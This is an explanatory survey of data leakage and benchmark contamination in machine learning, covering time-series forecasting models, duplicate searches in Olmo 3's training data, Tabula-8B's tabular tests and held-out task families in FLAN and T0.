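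*Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) compared original and cleaned test sets for ten molecular properties and also found a negligible effect. However, cleaning the test set does not change the trained model, so this comparison misses any improvement in predictions for similar molecules that came from training on the leaked ones.

Effects are much larger when the shared example nearly reveals the answer. *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* describes a model trained to predict a molecule's internal energy at two temperatures. If the same molecule is in the training data at one temperature and in the test data at the other, the error looks lower than it should. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) studied models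 that predict machine faults from short windows of sensor readings. Neighbouring windows can share all but one reading, and splitting them at random raised accuracy from between 20% and 60% to 99.9%. On the largest of the three datasets, a leak-free split still gave 84%, so leakage inflated accuracy there by at most 16 points.

### Few forecasting datasets that no model has seen

Many forecasting models now train on a large collection of time series, such as electricity use, traffic and rainfall, and then forecast other series without further training, so each new series is in effect a new task. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Leakage is direct when the training data included the test series itself, and indirect when they included a different but correlated series from the same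 period. For example, a model trained on German share prices from the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American share prices in those weeks.

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of these, or about 24, were absent from every model's training data and so could be used to compare all 22 models fairly. More datasets are available for comparing two models, because the data only has to be new to those two. Two models had trained on a set of Australian electricity data that was used as a supposedly unseen test for two others. Dataset names do not reliably show whether two datasets are the same. One electricity dataset circulates as both "Electricity" and "ECL", while two datasets of car journeys with the same name and year come from different companies.

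### Forecasts with and without the leak

The most direct evidence that Meyer and colleagues report comes from GIFT-Eval, a Salesforce forecasting benchmark that comes with its own leak-free training data. Its makers trained the forecasting model Moirai on this data and compared it with an earlier Moirai, whose training data included 0.1% of the benchmark's evaluation data. The earlier model's average absolute error, as a percentage of the true value, was lower by 8 percentage points on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. By model size, it was lower by 4 points for the small version, 13 for the middle one and 34 for the large one.

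These averages are less reliable than they look. In the table behind them, twelve forecast errors for hourly traffic in Seattle appear again under another dataset at different forecast lengths, presumably through a copying mistake. Depending on which block is left out, the medium-length average is anywhere from 11 to 17 points, though the other two averages hardly change. One result accounts for a third of the long-forecast average: the large model's error was 49% with the leak and 169% without it. Percentage errors can become very large when true values are close to zero. The two models also trained on different collections of data, so the leak was not the only difference between them.

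Meyer and colleagues also re-examined *FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares many forecasting models. Three of its test datasets had been in the training data of the models TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. On these datasets, Meyer and colleagues put the mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without the leak. Taken literally this is impossible, since a squared error cannot fall below zero and so cannot fall by more than 100%. They give no formula, but the figures make sense if they divided the difference by the leaky model's error:

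(clean error − leaky error) / leaky error = 1.84.

The clean error is then 2.84 times the leaky one, which makes the leaky error 65% lower. By the same conversion, a clean error that is 47% higher makes the leaky error 32% lower. On datasets without a leak, the best pretrained model had an advantage of only 0.3% to 14%, so a reduction of 32% to 65% would still be striking. But this comparison uses different models on three datasets, and some of the difference may come from the models' designs.

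As an example of indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) with passenger numbers in Madrid. The model was trained on bus, road and train traffic and then forecast metro traffic, which was not in its training data. When all the series had the same cut-off date, its average error was 439. When the bus, road and train series continued through the test period, the error fell by 43% to 248. Kearnes and colleagues made the same comparison with drug assays and got a very different result.

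Meyer and colleagues then tried a weaker leak. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices that were not in the test, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020. The two versions had almost the same amount of data, and the leak made up only about 1,600 of some 205,000 observations. Up to the start of May, the average error was 217 without the leak and 190 with it, a reduction of 12%. Ten repeats with different random seeds gave a 95% interval of about 2% to 23% for the reduction. Later in the year there was no difference. The experiment shows that such a leak can matter, but it covers only one crash and one test series, so it does not establish how large the effect usually is.

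### Why newer data is a poor comparison group

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison, which removes both kinds of leak. Recent benchmarks take related approaches. *It's TIME* offers 50 new datasets, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks models on new data as it arrives. Such benchmarks are good for choosing a model, but they cannot show how much a leak raised the older scores, because old and new data differ in other ways besides whether the model has seen them.

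In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured this problem with daily rainfall at American weather stations. They tested Chronos, a family of models that convert a series into tokens and predict them as a language model predicts words. Each test window had 512 days of rainfall followed by 64 days to forecast. The loss was cross-entropy, measured in nats, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what happened.

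Chronos was not trained on any records from one group of rain gauges. On these gauges, its loss was 10.2 nats (nearly 8%) lower for windows from mid-2024 onwards than for windows from 2010 to 2014. A leak cannot explain this difference. The newer rainfall had a different pattern, which a simple statistic could detect without a forecasting model.

Comparing gauges that were in the training data with the newer records would suggest that training on a gauge makes its rainfall harder to forecast, because the loss on the leaked windows was 12% higher. In a field where recent data is harder to predict, the same comparison would indicate a leak that did not exist.

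### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

Yang and colleagues therefore compared gauges over the same years. They took 300 windows from gauges in the Chronos training data and 300 from other gauges in the same national archive. Half of these other gauges were within 39 km of one in the training data. To confirm the leak, they converted the units and checked the first group day by day against the released training files. 299 of the 300 windows matched exactly, and they dropped the other.

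All four Chronos models had a higher loss on the leaked windows than on the outside gauges, though the loss should have been lower if having seen a window helped. For the model with 46 million parameters, the gap was 5.0 nats, compared with an average loss of 134.65 on the outside gauges. This was partly because the leaked windows had more rain to forecast, relative to the usual day-to-day change in rainfall. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to 3.15 nats, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89.

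The lower end of that interval is the largest advantage from the leak that is consistent with the data. It is 6.46/134.65, or 4.8% of the loss, and this bound ranged from 4.8% to 5.2% across the four models. Neighbouring gauges record the same storms, so they are not independent. When Yang and colleagues resampled nearby gauges together, in cells of two degrees of latitude and longitude, the bound rose to between 5.2% and 5.7%. An advantage of 4.8% would mean that the model gives about 10% more probability to the observed values than it would without the leak.

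The adjustment assumes that no other difference between the two groups matters. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose published lists of training data do not include these gauges. All five also did worse on the leaked windows. Compared with them, Chronos did 1.2% better on the gauges it had trained on, with an interval from 5.8% better to 3.3% worse. This check needs no adjustment for difficulty, but it assumes that difficult rainfall affects all the models similarly.

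### Planted copies

To find out how much exposure makes a leak detectable, Yang and colleagues continued training six models on 8,000 ordinary rainfall windows plus copies of 180 test windows. Some copies were exact, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and some were blends with another window. One exposure means training once on one whole copy. The researchers counted a form of leak as detectable if performance improved clearly more on the copied windows than on 400 windows never used in training.

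| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 exposures | Never | Never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | Never | Never |
| TimesFM, both versions | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Never | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small version | Never | Never | Never |

"Never" means not within 320 exposures. In a second run with more frequent checks, the larger Chronos model showed the effect after 8 exposures, so the full range for exact copies is 8 to 80 exposures. The same run showed no effect after a single exposure, but with only ten planted windows it could have missed an effect.

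These results may explain why the gap on the real gauges is small. Chronos trains on random stretches of its series, many of them mixed with others. Yang and colleagues estimate that it saw each day of a gauge's record about 1.2 times in unmixed form, and had about a one in 550 chance of seeing any particular 576-day window whole. The effect also grows quickly with exposure. In the smaller Chronos model, exact copies lowered the loss by an extra 2.2% after 10 exposures and 17% after 20.

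The thresholds probably do not carry over directly to the original training, because two conditions made the planted copies easier to memorise. The copies made up 19% of the data, and the model learned them last, so no later training could overwrite them.

### Why some estimates are large and others small

Part of the difference comes from how many times each model was trained on the leaked data. Lu and colleagues' model went through its training data once, and Chronos was trained on each rainfall record about once. Moirai made several passes through its data, which may help explain why the version trained on leaked data did so much better on GIFT-Eval.

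Model size may help explain why that result seems to conflict with the planting experiment, in which Moirai learned nothing from 320 exposures. The planting experiment used the small version, which had gained only 4 points from the leak on GIFT-Eval. The large version had gained 34 points, but Yang and colleagues could not get it to train stably on the planted data. They also describe the leaked GIFT-Eval data as the training portions of the benchmark's datasets, from which a model can learn a road's daily traffic pattern without memorising any test window.

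The relation between the leaked data and the answer matters at least as much. The number of bus passengers in Madrid on a given day is a good predictor of the number on the metro, while a compound's result in one drug assay may be a poor predictor of its result in another. The gain from related data also depends on the model. TimesFM benefited from near-duplicates and blends, while Chronos showed at most a weak effect from the blends. The same issue arises in text and code when training data contains a reworded test question.

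The choice of metric can hide or exaggerate the effect of a leak. Yang and colleagues also computed the two error metrics that Chronos evaluations usually report. About 73% of the days were dry, so the models' median forecast was usually zero, and one of the two metrics was identical for small and large models on at least 97% of the windows. A metric that does not change when the model is 35 times larger cannot show the effect of a leak either. The percentage errors in the Moirai comparison can exaggerate a leak, because a few very large values can dominate the average. A 5% change in cross-entropy is also not on the same scale as a 43% change in absolute error, so the percentages alone do not show which leak had the larger effect.

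Confounding can push an estimate in either direction. The leaked rain gauges were harder to forecast, which would have hidden a benefit of a few per cent in a simple comparison. In *FoundTS* the leaky and clean results came from different models, so a better design could look like the effect of a leak. The large estimates for forecasting mostly come from comparisons with less control over such differences. The S&P 500 experiment is the best controlled of these and gives the smallest estimate, 12%.

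### What a null result rules out

Under its assumptions, Yang and colleagues' bound rules out that having seen these particular records lowered the loss by more than about 5% to 6%, but it does not rule out a smaller advantage. A study of this size could reliably detect only a true gap of at least 11.5%. The bound is tighter than that only because the observed difference happened to be in the opposite direction from the one a leak would produce.

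The comparison also cannot detect a benefit that both groups share. Chronos had trained on other records of the same storms, and rainfall at the outside gauges had a median correlation of 0.63 with rainfall at nearby gauges in the training data. If this indirect leak improved the forecasts for both groups, the improvement cancelled out. Any benefit from what Chronos had learned about American weather in general also cancelled out, although many people would call that learning rather than leakage.

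Failing to detect a leak is weaker evidence than a bound on its effect. Yang and colleagues tested four methods that use a model's loss to guess whether it has trained on a given window. All four did no better than chance on the real gauges. On the planted data, three of the four were still close to chance after 20 exposures, when exact copies had lowered the loss by 17%. A developer who runs one of these three and finds nothing could still have a badly inflated score.

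A null result for one model does not imply a null result for another. The same planted windows were not detectable in Moirai but were detectable in TimesFM after ten exposures. Yang and colleagues also cite experiments with language models in which a single copy of a test set in the training data lowered the loss on that test set.

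## Searches of training data for test material

Researchers must know which test items leaked before they can compare leaked with clean data. If a developer has published its training data, researchers can search it for test items, which is more reliable than inferring leaks from the model's behaviour. Few developers publish this data, so most of the direct evidence comes from a handful of open models.

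### From exact matching to a judge

The simplest search converts all the text to lower case, standardises the spacing and looks for each test question in the training data, but it misses any question with even one changed word. Most developers therefore look for a shared n-gram, a run of n consecutive words that occurs in both texts. Published values of n range from 10 to 20. A smaller n catches more questions that have had a few words changed, but it also flags more stock phrases.

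A search for shared 13-word sequences can miss training items that match a test item in meaning. MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, includes "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", which is only ten words long and so can't contain a 13-word match. The training data of the language model Olmo 3 contains a function called VolSphere, in another programming language, that does the same calculation but shares almost no wording with the exercise. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes VolSphere, as well as more general problems that use the same algorithm as the test item.

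Some searches tolerate small differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one that is fast enough for trillions of words, and lists 36 benchmark items that it flagged and exact matching did not. For duplicates with entirely different wording, researchers usually turn to an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of a test item q and a training item c is

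cos(q, c) = q·c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The search keeps the training items closest to each test item.

Similar texts are not always duplicates, since two programming exercises can cover the same subject but need different solutions. In Olmo 3's data, less than 1% of the examined pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and even above 0.8 the share was only 60% to 85%. A person or a language model therefore has to read the most similar pairs and judge whether they are duplicates.

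A duplicate can escape at either step:

share of duplicates found = share retrieved × share of those that the judge accepts.

Researchers can estimate the judge's share by labelling some pairs by hand, and the retrieved share by planting copies and counting how many the search finds. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) altered 5,000 photographs, for instance by cropping, rotating or recolouring them, and searched for the originals among about 32,000. With their looser threshold, a similarity of 0.95, the search found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. It made at most about two false matches in ten million comparisons. Some of the alterations, such as inverted colours, are probably rare among real copies, so the search may find more than 16% of real altered copies. Even so, the leakage rates from a search this strict are minimums.

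### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of the data for Olmo 3's initial training and all the data for its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. They looked for problems from four benchmarks: MBPP, the competitive programming problems of CodeForces, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries of MuSR. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets. They used one language model to judge each pair of problem and match, and a stronger one to check the pairs the first had accepted.

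The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems, but none for the MuSR mysteries. Nearly two thirds of the confirmed CodeForces pairs had the same algorithm but different problem statements, and about 15% were close to word for word.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. On 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand, the first judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But they count a problem as duplicated if at least one of its many candidates is judged a duplicate, so even a low rate of false matches could greatly inflate the figures. If a judge wrongly accepted one candidate in a hundred, 63% of problems with no duplicates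 would appear to have one among 100 candidates. False matches do not threaten the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates and the first judge wrongly accepted only about 5% of non-duplicates. The CodeForces result is less certain, because it depends on 1,150 confirmed pairs, or two or three per problem, and a hand check with about twenty pairs of each kind is too small to establish that false matches are rare enough.

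A 100% result for MBPP is also less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain functions that find the volume of a sphere or pick out even numbers. A model that learned these from ordinary code has learned some programming. Its MBPP score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the model can solve problems unlike any it has seen.

Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates.

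| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared runs of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

This is partly a selection effect, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and the duplicates that remained were mostly of the kinds that such filters miss. But the problem is unlikely to be specific to Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at nine published descriptions of filtering by major developers. Only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

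They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles, and of about 70% of those with a grid of four by four or larger. A standard filter should have caught these copies. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and has since fixed the error.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original problems from both halves. Some duplicates were exact, and a program or language model made the others by changing the wording or details but keeping the solution. The training answers included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. The last column of the table is for a control benchmark, which tests a similar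 ability and shows whether the gain extends beyond the original benchmark.

| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR: no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates, most altered version | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
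| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP: no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training data. Accuracy on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

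The equal gains suggest that the model did not recall particular mysteries. A program generates all the MuSR stories from logic trees, so a duplicate of one mystery is also good practice for the others. Newly generated mysteries that duplicated nothing in the test might well have produced the same gain, but the experiment did not include that comparison. Training on the items in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR hardly changed the score. However, their similarity was at most about 0.4 and none was a mystery of this kind, so they could not have provided the same practice.

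The ZebraLogic results give little support for a general effect. Exact copies helped, but semantic duplicates mostly had no effect, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost nine points. The results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already been trained on about half the puzzles.

### Duplicates at a natural rate

Training only on duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed a smaller number into ordinary training data. In the MBPP search, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 items for each test problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They then trained three models on the mixture, going through it ten times. The scores are from the end of training.

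| Model | Clean data, other half | Semantic duplicates, other half | Exact copies, other half | Exact copies, duplicated half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the test items raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Exact copies let the Qwen models memorise almost every answer in the duplicated half, and still helped them on the other half.

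The Olmo result is the least certain of the three. Halfway through training, the clean and contaminated versions scored almost the same on the other half, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The final gap arose partly because the clean version fell to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects.

The rate is realistic for a single test item but less realistic for the whole mixture. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are among the most common material in any collection of code, while MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Murder mysteries of one design made up 5% of the training examples, far more than a model would normally see. The experiment shows that a modest amount of closely matched training can add ten points, but not that existing MuSR scores are ten points too high.

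### What a control benchmark can show

A flat control score is evidence of inflation only if real improvement would have raised it. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show any progress. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, which better logic would not necessarily help answer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend a control that is from the same field as the benchmark and on which the model scores well above chance.

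Only MBPP had a control that met this standard. The control was HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions, and Olmo 3 already solved more than half of its problems. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model gained 11.7 points on HumanEval but only 7.2 points on the MBPP problems without duplicates. Shallow generalisation would have produced a larger gain on MBPP than on HumanEval. The duplicates were new solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 with a comment for each line of code, so they may simply have taught the model to program better, and much of the gain looks like real learning.

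Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used control benchmarks to test how later training changes the effect of a leak. They trained four small models on 25 billion more tokens, placing five copies of the test questions from MBPP and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, early in the data. Scores jumped when the models trained on the copies, then fell back almost to those of clean models as training continued. They then trained both the contaminated and clean models on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no leak. The contaminated models again scored higher, by two to four points in most cases.

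When that later training had the models imitate worked solutions, the contaminated versions gained an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. When it used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also gained a smaller advantage on the controls. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into general skill. This is doubtful for mathematics, because the control, GSMPlus, consists of edited GSM8K questions, and a model that remembers the original may find the edited version easier. HumanEval does not have this problem. The gaps are also small. With the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the margin of error on the difference between two models can be almost four points, so the evidence is mainly that most of the gaps are in the same direction.

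### Tabula-8B and its tables

Tables are harder to search than text because the order of rows and columns carries no meaning and the same column can have different names in different copies. Tabula-8B is a version of Llama 3-8B, trained on about four million tables from the web, that predicts a missing value in a table from the other columns and a few example rows. Its developers reported accuracy 5 to 15 points higher than standard methods when only a few examples were available. They acknowledged that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in the training data, but argued from earlier work on other kinds of model that this had little effect.

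In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B on 165 of its test datasets. They first compared the model with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On a dataset about strokes, both scored 94.9%. The model did no better than the baseline on 65 of the 165 datasets. Its median advantage over the baseline was 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions, −0.3 points on questions with several categories, and about 33 points on questions about which quarter of the range of values a number falls in.

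They then searched the training tables for test material from the datasets with the highest scores, and found three forms of leak.

| Form of leak | Test question | Found in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole test set | Is this woman in the labour force? | All 753 rows with their answers, some columns under other names |
| Single records with the answer | In which quarter of its range was Bitcoin's closing price on this day? | Each of two example days, in three or four places, with the closing price |
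| The task without the records | On which weekday did this exercise session take place? | No sessions, but 844 records in unrelated tables that pair one sample date with its weekday |

Removing rows that match the test set would not help with the last of these, because the training data contains none of the exercise records. The model can answer if it has learned from railway timetables and power-grid logs that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday. That knowledge is useful to someone who wants the weekday, but the 99.4% accuracy on this dataset is almost no evidence of whether the model can learn a pattern from an unfamiliar table. The Bitcoin question has a further weakness, since the other columns include the day's opening price, which usually reveals the answer.

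Gorla and Puduppully found some form of leak in eight of the ten datasets with the highest scores. They did not systematically search the training data for the low-scoring datasets, so it is not known whether leaks are less common there. In their Pokémon example, they took 98 items that a comparison model had got wrong and found all of them in the training data with the right answers. They did not also search for items that Tabula-8B got wrong, which they would have needed to do to link the leak to its success.

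### A model that had never trained on tables

For comparison, Gorla and Puduppully trained a second version of Llama 3-8B on 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca collection, with no tables. On the 119 datasets with yes-or-no or category questions, this model averaged 58.6%, or 92.2% of Tabula-8B's 63.5%. Llama 3-8B without either kind of training averaged 47.7%. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that learning to follow instructions explains most of Tabula-8B's performance.

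The figure of 92.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the majority-class baseline, which ignores the table, averaged about 57%, or 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Tabula-8B beat that baseline by 6.5 points, and the comparison model beat it by only 1.6. By this measure, training on tables accounts for most of Tabula-8B's small advantage over the baseline, although Gorla and Puduppully show that leaked datasets contributed a good deal to that advantage.

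The questions about quarters of a range give clearer evidence. The comparison model had never seen this answer format and did poorly, so Gorla and Puduppully added 10,000 examples of the format from 20 other datasets. On the 14 remaining datasets without financial data, the comparison model then scored 6.7 points above the baseline and Tabula-8B scored 6.5 points above it. On the 12 financial datasets, Tabula-8B still led the comparison model by 17.9 points, as one would expect if the lead came from leaked prices. But the comparison model was 48 points above the baseline on those datasets too, so most of Tabula-8B's gain over the baseline did not require a leak.

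### When the task itself is in the training data

The idea that a task can leak without its test items predates these audits. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, pointed out that a zero-shot test assumes the model has seen no examples of the task, and a few-shot test assumes it has seen only a few. Training data that includes examples of the task breaks these assumptions even if it doesn't include the test questions. Li and Flanigan called this task contamination and looked for it in 12 models released between 2020 and 2023, including several versions of GPT-3.

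The models were much more likely to beat the majority-class baseline on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. Li and Flanigan checked that the later datasets were no harder than the earlier ones for models trained specifically on each dataset. For some models, however, there were only three later datasets. The models are also old, so their failures on new tasks are weak evidence about current models.

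Li and Flanigan could inspect the instruction data of two models derived from LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of judging film reviews, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a test of inference between sentences, and Vicuna gained 10.6 points on that task. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples. Instruction training in general can also raise scores, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the examples.

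Developers now sometimes check for leaked test tasks before training. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for a command-line agent with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, about five million pairs. No pair shared a run of 13 words. They then ranked the pairs by several measures of shared vocabulary and notation, and a language model read the 190 most likely matches in full to see whether they had the same goal, starting conditions and constraints under different names. It judged none to be contaminated.

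This is more careful than an n-gram filter alone, and it makes copied or lightly reworded tasks unlikely. But the judge saw only 190 pairs, all of which shared words or symbols. A task with the same structure but different vocabulary would probably have ranked too low to be included, and that was the most common kind of duplicate in the Olmo 3 search. The judge also treated shared methods and domain knowledge as acceptable, so its finding of zero duplicates doesn't rule out many by Spiesberger and colleagues' standard.

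### Why overlap does not by itself show inflation

A search estimates how much of a test has leaked, but not how much the leak changes the score on the leaked items. That change can be close to zero or negative.

Leaked test material can also lower a score, as it did with ImageNet. Ramos and colleagues found 789 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in its training set. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got 30% of these right, compared with 80% of all the validation photographs. This was because 778 of the 789 had a different label in training, which the classifier had apparently learned. It made no mistakes on the 11 photographs with the same label in both sets. Leaving out the leaked photographs raised its overall accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%. Some of the leaked photographs may be hard to classify in any case, because a picture that got two different labels probably shows more than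 one thing.

A leak can also raise scores sharply on the affected items while barely changing the average. OpenCLIP's training set of 400 million captioned images included close copies of 2,281 of the same validation photographs. The model got 67.7% of those right and 53.5% of the others. Because fewer than one photograph in twenty had leaked, its overall score was only 0.6 points higher than its score on the photographs without a known copy.

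The overlap was much larger for ZebraLogic, but the effect still seems to have been modest. Olmo 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning that used the leaked puzzles. If the leak caused the whole rise, it added about nine points to the score on the leaked half. The score had already risen by more than ten points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies. Spiesberger and colleagues later trained the model ten times over on exact copies of puzzles with worked solutions, and it still solved fewer than half of those puzzles.

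In the Olmo 3 search, easy CodeForces problems were more likely than hard ones to have duplicates, so a higher score on the duplicated problems would not by itself show that the duplicates had helped.

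## Language models tested on task families left out of training

Nobody outside a few companies can check all the text a language model was trained on, but developers control what goes into the later stages of training. In 2021 two groups tested whether training a model on many kinds of text task in these stages improves its performance on kinds left out. Wei and colleagues called their model FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) described a smaller model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Both models were trained on plain-English requests, with whole task families left out.

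Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each family they tested, using nearly all the other families. Sanh and colleagues trained one model without four families: natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), coreference (who or what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and telling apart the senses of a word.

With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 with about a sixteenth of the parameters. FLAN's count uses the prompt wording that scored best for each dataset on labelled development examples from the held-out task. GPT-3's published scores probably came from tuned wordings too, so the comparison may still be fair, but scores obtained this way are not strictly scores on unseen tasks. For T0, Sanh and colleagues reported the median score over all wordings, and used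 only the training families to choose which saved version of the model to test.

Training on other task families seemed to help. FLAN's average score on three left-out families was still rising when Wei and colleagues added the last of the seven available training families. But the same training made their models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on left-out families, while T0 improved even with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T0's different pre-training or more varied prompts may explain the difference.

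### Where natural language inference ends

Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase data from training when they tested on inference, but Sanh and colleagues trained on it. Sanh and colleagues argued that two sentences are paraphrases only if each follows from the other, while an inference task tests only one direction. One of them read through two inference datasets and found almost no examples that were also paraphrases.

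Sanh and colleagues left sentence completion out of training, partly because choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage can amount to inference. Wei and colleagues classed the same kind of dataset as common sense and trained on it. Each group therefore trained its model on tasks that the other considered too similar to the test.

The published scores can't show which choice mattered more, because FLAN and T0 also differ in size and design. Other differences in training can also change such scores considerably, as T0's variants show. On RTE, a set of inference questions, T0's median accuracy was 81%. A variant trained on several more datasets scored 65%, and one trained on even more scored 85%, although none of the three was trained on inference tasks. Measuring the effect of paraphrase data would require training the same model with and without it, preferably several times.

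HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage. T0, which had not trained on sentence completion, scored 34%, while the variant trained on HellaSwag's training examples scored 86%. T0 scored 58% when it received only the unfinished passage, without an instruction, so nearly half of the gap came from the prompt format. An unfamiliar format can therefore make a score on a new task too low. On two other sentence-completion datasets, which the variant had not trained on, it scored only two or three points higher than T0, but T0 was already above 90% on both.

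A dataset assigned to one task family can also contain another family's task. Sanh and colleagues mention ReCoRD, a question-answering dataset whose questions all amount to coreference. They left it out of T0's training, but say it was impractical to check every dataset for such questions.

### Instructions that carry no information

Early experiments cast doubt on whether a good score on a left-out family shows that the model worked out what to do from the instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models on a few labelled examples of inference, using more than 30 wordings of the request. The models often learned as fast with irrelevant or misleading wordings as with correct ones. The words the models had to give as answers mattered more than the meaning of the request.

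Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions used in multi-task training. In one version they cut the task definitions down to a description of the possible outputs, and in another they gave examples with wrong answers. The resulting models did about as well on unseen tasks as models trained with the original instructions. Kung and Peng concluded that much of the benefit of instruction training may come from learning the output format and guessing.

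Wei and colleagues' model did much worse on left-out families when its training data had no instructions. This seems to conflict with Kung and Peng's result, but Kung and Peng kept the description of the answer, which is lost when the whole instruction is removed. Both results make sense if much of an instruction's value comes from that description.

Some of a model's ability to solve tasks from left-out families may not come from instruction training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses without the requests, and they still learned to follow instructions. Models trained only to write poetry could also write recipes. A few hand-written rules for adjusting a pre-trained model's word probabilities also produced instruction following. Leaving a family out of instruction training may therefore remove little of what the model uses to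 solve its tasks.

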